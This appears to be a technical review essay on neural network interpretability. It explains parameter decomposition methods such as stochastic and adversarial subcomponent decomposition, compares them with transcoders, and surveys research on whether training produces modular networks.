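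A weight matrix can have more useful parts than its rank. The pentagon network, for example, stores five features in two dimensions, so its first weight matrix has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into two parts, and most inputs use both. Splitting it by column instead gives five matrices, each with one of the original columns and zeros elsewhere. These also add up to the original, but when only one feature is on, the network needs only one of them.

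### From attributions to random masks

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues started this line of work in January 2025 with *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which had three aims. The parts should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any given input, and each part should have low rank and span few layers. For each input, their method used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output. It then ran the network with only the k highest-scoring parts and adjusted them to reproduce the original output. The method recovered the known structure of three toy networks, including one that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

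The method was hard to use on larger networks. Every part was as big as the whole network, so a thousand parts took a thousand times the memory. Researchers also had to choose k in advance, and gradients are often a poor guide to what happens when a part is removed.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced the full-size parts with rank-one matrices, each belonging to a single weight matrix. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, such a part takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. The paper also replaced the gradient scores with small trained networks that predict how much of each part can be removed on a given input, and tested the predictions by removing random amounts of the parts. The new method worked on all the earlier toy networks and on two harder ones on which the first method had failed.

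Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the stochastic method to transformers. They decomposed GPT-2-small using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf, and found 96 active parts. Suppressing one or two of these sharply lowered the probability of the right sport for one athlete and had little effect on other examples. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. Two sentences use little of what a network has learned, and Christensen and Smith warn that training the decomposition can then write a new computation into the unused parts instead of describing the original one. They added a loss to discourage this.

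### The adversarial method

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed nearly all the weight matrices of a small language model. The project was led from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their method works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder Δ:

```
W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ
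```

Each subcomponent reads the input along one direction, v, and writes to the output along another, u. The remainder is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents, so adding it to that sum always gives the original weights exactly.

2. Run the original network on some text and pass its activations to a second network. For every subcomponent at every token position, this network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing any amount of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged, and 1 means that all of it must stay. The remainder always has importance 0.

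3. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask, with r anywhere between 0 and 1:

```
mask = g + (1 − g) r
```

   If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1.

4. Choose the values of r in two ways, once at random and once by an adversarial search for the values that change the output most.

5. Run the network with the masked weights and compare its predictions with the original ones. Then adjust the subcomponents and the second network to shrink the difference while keeping the importances low.

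### Why every combination must be removable

Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, and a decomposition writes it as 2 + 5 − 5 and marks only the 2 as needed. Removing both of the other parts leaves 2, so the output is correct. Removing only the −5 leaves 7. With masks of 0.8 on the 5 and 0.3 on the −5, the weight becomes 2 + 4 − 1.5 = 4.5. The decomposition fails unless both extra parts have importance 1. That importance adds a penalty to the training loss, so training favors decompositions without them.

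A test that always removed all the unneeded parts together would miss this problem, and it would also accept a lookup table. Someone could invent one part per training text, each producing the right output for its text by itself, and then add one more part so that the total matches the weights. These parts would describe the training texts but not how the network works. Requiring every combination of unneeded parts to be removable rules this out, because the parts for other texts would interfere once their masks rose above zero. It also means that if one set of parts explains the first input and another set explains the second, the two sets together should give the right output on both.

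Random masks alone are not a thorough test. If an error appears only when 20 particular masks are all below one half, random sampling finds it about once in a million tries. When the team trained without the adversarial search, a later search could find masks that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

An unlimited search would be too strict, however. Suppose 100 idle circuits in superposition each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random. Their total usually has a magnitude of around 0.1. If the search removed only the negative contributions, the total would be about 0.5. To prevent this, the team tests a finished decomposition with the same values of r for all the texts in a batch.

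Training combines five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst masks found | Make unneeded subcomponents removable in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | Keep the output accurate under typical masks |
| Importance minimality | Total causal importance | Use few subcomponents at each position |
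| Frequency minimality | Importance of subcomponents that are needed often | Separate unrelated jobs |
| Remainder size | Squared entries of Δ | Keep the computation in the subcomponents |

The frequency loss discourages combining two unrelated circuits into one subcomponent, which can happen when they add up to a rank-one matrix. If each circuit matters at 250 of 1,000 positions, with no overlap, total importance is 500 whether one subcomponent holds both circuits or two hold one each. The frequency loss multiplies each subcomponent's position count by roughly the base-2 logarithm of that count, which gives 4,484 for one combined subcomponent and 3,986 for two separate ones.

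### A language model in 9,972 subcomponents

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The team decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million parameters, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were in use, meaning that their average causal importance was above one millionth. An average of 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those in use, had an importance above zero at each token position.

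The subcomponents needed at one position can be described with relatively few numbers. A set of 205 subcomponents contains between 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, depending on which matrices they come from, or 1.1% to 2.8% of the number of decomposed parameters. This doesn't mean that the whole network could be stored in so little space, because different positions use different subcomponents.

Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so their combined rank is at most 18,432. The 9,972 subcomponents in use are 54% of that maximum, which suggests that much of the computation uses fewer directions than the matrices allow. The matrices' combined rank could still exceed 9,972, because the weights also include the nearly unused subcomponents and the remainder. Even a tiny remainder can have full rank, just as changing one entry of the XOR network's matrix from 1 to 1.1 raised its rank from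 one to two.

The first layer has 3,709 subcomponents in use and the second only 848. In the second layer's attention, the query matrix has 15, the key matrix 48, the output matrix 97 and the value matrix 226.

Many subcomponents respond to recognisable kinds of text, such as the word "it", or coordinating conjunctions like "and" and "but". To test this more systematically, the team showed a language model several texts that activate a subcomponent and one that does not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When the team ignored importances below 0.1, the model did about as well with the subcomponents as with the units of the main rival methods.

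### What the masked model loses

The table shows how well the model predicts new text when the remainder is gone and the subcomponents are masked in different ways.

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
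| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Pretraining compute recovered is the percentage of its training that the original model had completed when it first reached the masked model's loss. A value of 12% means that the masked model predicts text only as well as the original did 12% of the way through training. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small increase in loss can lower this percentage a lot. The rise from 2.71 to 2.72 is equivalent to losing nearly a fifth of the training.

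The average of 205 subcomponents per position corresponds to the fourth row, so the short description recovers only 12% of the compute. Random masks recover more because they leave the supposedly unneeded subcomponents partly on, which implies that those subcomponents are still useful together. Steiner warned about this kind of loss, where an account of the main computation leaves out many small contributions.

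Few other studies report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues cite 10% for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder. Their own result covers the whole network, but the two models are so different that we can't tell much from the comparison about which method is better.

The decomposition also fails under a longer adversarial search. The team measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. It rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would score at most about 10.8. The search could weaken subcomponents only to the extent that the method had marked them as unneeded, so some combinations of these supposedly unneeded subcomponents matter a great deal.

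The team doesn't want complete robustness, because of the problem with idle circuits, but thinks much more is achievable. They suggest asking whether the decomposition holds up under the removals someone would actually make. That may be enough for ordinary editing, but it is less reassuring for a safety audit, where auditors would need to know that the ignored parts can't combine to do something important.

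### Comparison with methods that split activations

Most earlier attempts to break networks into interpretable parts, including sparse autoencoders, worked on activations. Transcoders also work on activations. They predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at once. A per-layer transcoder approximates one MLP layer, while each unit of a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the predicted outputs of later MLP layers.

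These methods learn a substitute for part of the network, and the substitute may get the right answer in a different way from the original. Subcomponents, by contrast, always combine into weights that the original architecture could have had. This makes them easier to relate to the original computation, though it doesn't guarantee that they describe it correctly.

The team first compared subcomponents with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active units, the subcomponents raised the loss less, whether the team counted units per matrix, units per MLP layer or active parameters. But the subcomponents were trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce activations layer by layer.

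The team then also trained transcoders on the final output. One version gave each transcoder the original model's activations, and the other gave it activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and for subcomponents with importance above zero.

| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with errors |
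|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

With matched training, the best transcoders beat the subcomponents under the conditions they were trained for, but failed badly under the others. The team concluded that the transcoders had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors. The subcomponents were much more stable across conditions. Their loss rose by more than it did in the whole-model test (0.23), so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

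Activation methods also tend to split features further as more units become available. The number of transcoder units in use grew roughly in line with the number available. In contrast, the number of subcomponents active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the team varied the number available by a factor of eight. Masking explains the difference, because the output would be too large if several narrow copies of one subcomponent were all active together.

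The team also checked for splitting by comparing directions. They found that 57% of the units in a small per-layer transcoder had more than one close match in a larger transcoder. The figure for subcomponents was 2.7%, but this is weaker evidence against splitting than the steady count, because subcomponents from separate runs often point in different directions and many may have had no close match.

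### Attention spread over several heads

Transcoders replace MLP layers, but researchers have found attention harder to split into parts. The usual unit is the attention head, but a computation can be spread over several heads. A layer's query matrix contains the weights for all its heads, so a single subcomponent of that matrix can act on many of them.

In the second layer, one query subcomponent is needed at 96.7% of positions and one key subcomponent at 99.8%. Together they direct attention towards recent tokens in several heads, so single heads would have been the wrong units for analysing this behaviour. Removing this query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had strongly attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference.

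Another query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually affects attention only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes before the verb. This is because it needs a matching key subcomponent, and the two main ones respond to words like "it" and "there". The query subcomponent acts mostly through two attention heads.

The first pair is less useful as a module, because nobody can ignore a part that is needed almost everywhere. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant expected the method to have trouble if a layer contained many circuits that were all used at every position. The method separates parts by when they are needed, so it has little basis for separating circuits that are always needed together.

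### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, editing it should change that job without affecting others. The team tried this on emoticons such as ":)". They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one, kept its read direction, and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o".

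For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters to make the same change while leaving other predictions alone. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the rest of the dataset more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

The team says it cherry-picked the example, choosing the task because a few subcomponents seemed to handle only emoticons. The edit shows that a subcomponent's apparent role can predict the effect of changing it. It doesn't show that most abilities can be edited this way, or that decomposition is the best way to edit them.

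### Whether the parts are found or imposed

The method assumes some modularity from the start. It searches for rank-one parts that can be left out on most inputs, and it penalises frequent use. This penalty favours sparse parts whether or not they are the network's natural divisions, so the low count of 205 isn't independent evidence of modules.

Several results suggest that the parts are more than a product of the penalties. The stochastic method recovered known structure in toy networks, and the number of subcomponents in use barely changed when more were available. Removing subcomponents from the original model also had specific effects. After the text "<u,v", the model gave the closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so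 it still predicted that something would close. This falls short of a double dissociation, which would also require a removal that harmed the other symbols but not ">".

Runs with different random starts gave only partly similar subcomponents. The team matched each subcomponent with its most similar counterpart in another run. The average cosine was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents, which match only if both directions do, the average was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Transcoders trained on the final output were about as inconsistent or slightly more so, but per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81.

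The team suggests that networks may have many equally faithful decompositions, since many settings of their weights compute the same function. If so, a particular subcomponent could be useful for describing the network without being part of the only correct description. Claims about modules would be safer if they rested on properties that recur across runs, such as the number of subcomponents needed or the effect of removing a group of them.

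### Scale and the difficulty of a complete account

In their post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The compute required will be one obstacle. The network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps decompose. It processed about 13 billion tokens during the decomposition, a quarter of the roughly 52 billion used to train the model. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, running this network alone took about twice as much compute as training the model.

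A list of subcomponents also isn't an explanation. For the "<u,v" example, the team drew a graph of how strongly 14 subcomponents influenced one another. Nobody could calculate the model's output from this graph, because it doesn't show how the subcomponents combine at the nonlinear functions. The team calls the graph a very incomplete account of even this one prediction.

Other groups have moved away from seeking complete accounts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the main goal had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey wrote that a complete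 account had proven difficult, but that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable.

Anthropic also had practical reasons for the change. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and the company needs to investigate misbehaviour soon after it happens. Lindsey now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The decision is evidence that fully decomposing a network is slow and hard, but it doesn't show that networks have no parts to find.

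## Why training might or might not produce modules

Whether a network has separate parts depends on how training shaped it. In a 2023 post, Rimsky accepted that interpreting a network could in theory be as hard as breaking a code, but gave several reasons to expect modules: the world is modular, the architecture limits which solutions a network can reach, and a learner that improves step by step finds separable pieces more easily. Each reason has some experimental support, but none guarantees modules.

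### A modular task with mixed solutions

If the world divides into parts that people can understand separately, a network that models it might divide the same way. Qian, Liang and Fiete tested this in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), using a task made of four independent parts. A network with three hidden layers received four unrelated numbers and had to output a different nonlinear function of each. Four separate channels would have been enough, but ordinary training produced a network that mixed the inputs and then unmixed them before the output.

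Mixed solutions vastly outnumber modular ones. If two linear layers only have to reproduce their input, their weight matrices must satisfy W₂W₁ = I. W₁ can be any invertible matrix, as long as W₂ is its inverse. A modular solution has the same loss as a mixed one but requires zeros in particular places, which almost no invertible matrix has.

Training can still favour some of these solutions. *Learning the identity* (2026) studied a similar linear network with residual connections and found that SGD consistently converges to particular solutions among many equally good ones. In deeper versions, the interior layers became scaled orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors and scale them all by the same factor. Such matrices can mix channels thoroughly, so training can consistently favour certain solutions without favouring modular ones.

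### Architecture as a constraint

Building the right division into a network can help it generalize much better. Qian and colleagues trained networks to compute a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using only examples in which both inputs had the same sign. Modular networks, which processed the two inputs separately before combining them, did almost as well when the signs differed, while fully connected networks did much worse. But two or three of 20 modular networks learned a different solution that fitted the training examples and failed elsewhere.

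The designers of this network knew in advance how the task divided, but nobody knows this for language. A transformer's fixed parts also share one residual stream, so they impose a much weaker separation. In Béna and Goodman's two-digit network, weak separation had little effect.

### Learning one piece at a time

Rimsky's argument about step-by-step learning applies both to pieces that work in parallel and to pieces that build on one another. Suppose a task has two parts, each with 1,000 candidate solutions. A search has to try at most 2,000 candidates if solving either part improves the score, but it may have to try a million combinations if only the correct pair does.

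This explains why separable problems are easier to learn, but a greedy learner accepts any improvement, including a redundant one. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. The model needs arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic properly, so it may develop arithmetic shortcuts that work only in calculus. It would then have two mechanisms for arithmetic. Csordás and colleagues found a similar lack of reuse when they used masks to test networks.

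### Changing goals and costly connections

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) used simulated evolution to produce small logic circuits with four inputs. The goal was to compute either (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W) or the same formula with OR in place of AND. Under a fixed goal, the circuits usually had no clear modules. When the goal switched every 20 generations, they evolved a separate module for each XOR, so adapting to each switch took only a few changes.

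Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, produced modules without changing the goal. They selected small neural networks for both performance and low connection costs, and these became more modular than networks selected for performance alone. Filan and colleagues cite this work as a reason to prune their image classifiers, but most of the classifiers remained only weakly clustered. Penalizing connections may therefore have less effect late in gradient training.

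### Noise that grows with activity

Qian and colleagues found a cause that works with gradient training. They added random noise to each hidden activation h, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. In a network with one hidden layer, the noise raises the expected squared error by

```
σ² × sum of (outgoing weight)² × |h|^α
```

where σ sets the strength of the noise and the sum covers every outgoing weight of every hidden unit.

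If α is 0, the noise doesn't depend on activity and acts as a penalty on squared weights. Rotating the hidden units doesn't change this penalty, so mixing doesn't increase it, and the networks stayed mixed. When α was 1 or 2, the networks that computed four functions divided into four clusters.

Noise can favour separation. Suppose two linear hidden units pass on the numbers p and q. Each unit can store one of the numbers, or one unit can store (p + q)/√2 and the other (p − q)/√2.

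| Input | α | Extra error, separate | Extra error, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1, q = 0 | 1 | σ² | 1.41σ² |
| p = 1, q = 1 | 1 | 2σ² | 1.41σ² |
| Any | 2 | (p² + q²)σ² | (p² + q²)σ² |

When α is 1, separation is better if the inputs are rarely active together. Qian and colleagues found modules in a linear network when only one input was active at a time. When α is 2, separation and mixing are equally good, and their linear network stayed mixed. With this α, modules appeared only in nonlinear networks.

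They got similar results without noise by penalising the product of each squared activation and the squares of its outgoing weights. Modules were weaker with tanh or sigmoid units, whose outputs level off. Dropout also produced modules, because the variance it adds grows with the square of the activation. This may help explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clustered.

Stronger noise made networks more modular but less accurate. The number of training examples needed for modules to appear also grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a network needs examples that lie close together. If each input's range must be split into five intervals, four inputs give 625 cells to fill with examples, while ten give about 9.8 million. A learner that knew the division in advance could treat each input separately and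 would need only about as many examples as for one input. The calculation assumes that examples fill the whole space evenly, which text doesn't do, so we can't use the result to estimate how much data a language model would need.

### Reasons for parts to overlap

A network saves capacity by using the same parts for more than one task. If two tasks each need 100 units, and 60 of those units do steps that both tasks share, separate networks use 200 units in total and a shared network uses 140. But the shared steps could form a module of their own, like a function that two parts of a program call. The saving is therefore an argument only against giving each task its own separate module.

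Superposition is a stronger reason to expect overlap, because networks benefit when rare features share neurons. The ordinary training loss also has no term that rewards readability, so a readable network and an unreadable one have the same loss if they make the same predictions.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training tends to produce what they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if several disconnected mechanisms handle one concept, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another. For contrast, they used networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures.

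In Picbreeder, a small neural network drew each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the wiring and weights of the chosen networks to make the next generation. Nobody had to set a target, and one lineage happened to produce a picture of a skull.

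The researchers rewrote the evolved skull network as an ordinary layered network that did the same computation. They then gave the same layout new random weights and trained it with SGD to reproduce the skull image. The two networks' outputs looked the same, but their hidden units differed when each unit's activation was plotted at every pixel. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and different units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units showed irregular patterns, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

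Changing single weights showed a similar difference. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while in the trained network, such changes distorted the picture incoherently. The difference remained when the researchers used ReLU units or moved the weights in random directions, so a poor choice of axes probably doesn't explain it.

The comparison favours the evolved network in one respect, because the skull picture was originally produced by a network with this structure. People's choices had shaped that network's ancestors over many generations, whereas the trained network was given one finished picture and no reward for producing sensible variations. Kumar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given a Picbreeder picture as a fixed target, produced much larger networks than the originals, so the algorithm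 alone doesn't explain the difference.

Their evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but failed in all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as clear evidence of separate mechanisms for adding. But a single mechanism could also produce this result if it received less accurate information about the animals. GPT-4 solved both problems, but that doesn't show whether it used a single mechanism.

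### Replies to the skull experiment

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that depth and wiring affect whether compositional structure emerges. They repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in their layer, then retrained the network. In one case this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left units with clearer symmetry. Three standard pruning methods produced no comparable structure at the same size. The best depth differed from picture to picture, and both shallower and deeper networks did worse.

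One modularity score is the share of nonzero weights that can change slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the picture. A weight with almost no effect would also count, so the score measures stability more directly than modularity.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) kept gradient descent but trained a second, smaller network to compress the main network's activations. They penalized the main network for activations that the second could not reconstruct. Some networks trained this way drew a Picbreeder butterfly using more symmetric units, though the results varied with the random initialization.

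They also trained a transformer on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often fit the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With weight decay alone, the median network took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. The best version of the penalty cut this to 8,000. One version used a second network with fixed random weights, and even that cut it to 33,000. Because the penalty rewards activations that can be compressed to a few numbers, the faster learning is evidence that low-dimensional structure helps, but not that separate modules do.

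Sheppard and colleagues consider the evidence on large language models mixed. They suggest that representations may be orderly for topics with plenty of training data and fractured where data is scarce.

### Training for small circuits

In 2021, Filan and colleagues rewarded separation directly by adding a penalty based on the eigenvalues that measure how easily a network divides into groups. The penalty made small networks that classify digits more clustered, with little loss of accuracy. Because calculating eigenvalues takes a lot of computation for large networks, they also tried a method that needs less. They randomly assigned neurons to groups before training, then strengthened the weights within groups and weakened those between them.

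Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI later applied a much stricter constraint to transformers in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform the task when the activations of all other units were fixed at their averages. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

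One circuit, with nine connections in total, selects the right quotation mark to close a string. One neuron detects an opening quote, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would dilute this average and cause mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

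Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. This doesn't establish a double dissociation, because performance on other tasks may have suffered too. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections in total, most of them outside the circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But one weight can still take part in several circuits.

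Among models of the same size, those with more zero weights made worse predictions. Larger models improved the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

### What experts specialise in

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Kumar and colleagues note that this design could keep functions separate, but could also force several experts to learn the same thing.

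In toy models with artificial data, *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that experts represented features more separately than ordinary layers did, at a comparable loss. Experts came to represent groups of related features when the starting weights encouraged it. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) extended the comparison to large models and found that the advantage over ordinary layers grew as the router used a smaller fraction of the experts. It recommends interpreting whole experts instead of single neurons.

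Some of the specialisation is by language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly two models routed Hebrew and English tokens to each expert. In a Qwen model, 44 experts favoured English, 28 favoured Hebrew, and the remaining 43.8% were shared. In a Nemotron model, most experts were shared. The comparison averaged routing across all layers for experts with the same number. Expert 5 in one layer has no special connection to expert 5 in another, so the averages may understate specialisation within layers. The figures also measure only where tokens go, so they don't show which abilities would survive if someone removed an expert.

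### Which conditions hold in large language models

| Condition | What it produced | In the training of large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Changing goals with shared subgoals | Modules in evolved logic circuits | The text varies, but pretraining keeps one goal, predicting the next token |
| A cost on connections | Modules in small evolved networks | Weight decay shrinks weights but doesn't specifically remove connections |
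| Noise that grows with activity | Modules in small networks with separable tasks | Dropout adds such noise, but many large models train without it |
| Very few nonzero weights | Small, readable circuits in small transformers | Rare, because training becomes inefficient |
| Experts with sparse routing | Partial specialisation | Common |

Of these conditions, only expert routing is common in large models, and evidence that it separates whole abilities is still limited. Yet Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning in large models, without adding any pressure towards modularity. Models use these broad abilities on different texts, so a modular world may be enough to separate them. There is less reason to expect this to separate the smaller steps that many abilities share.
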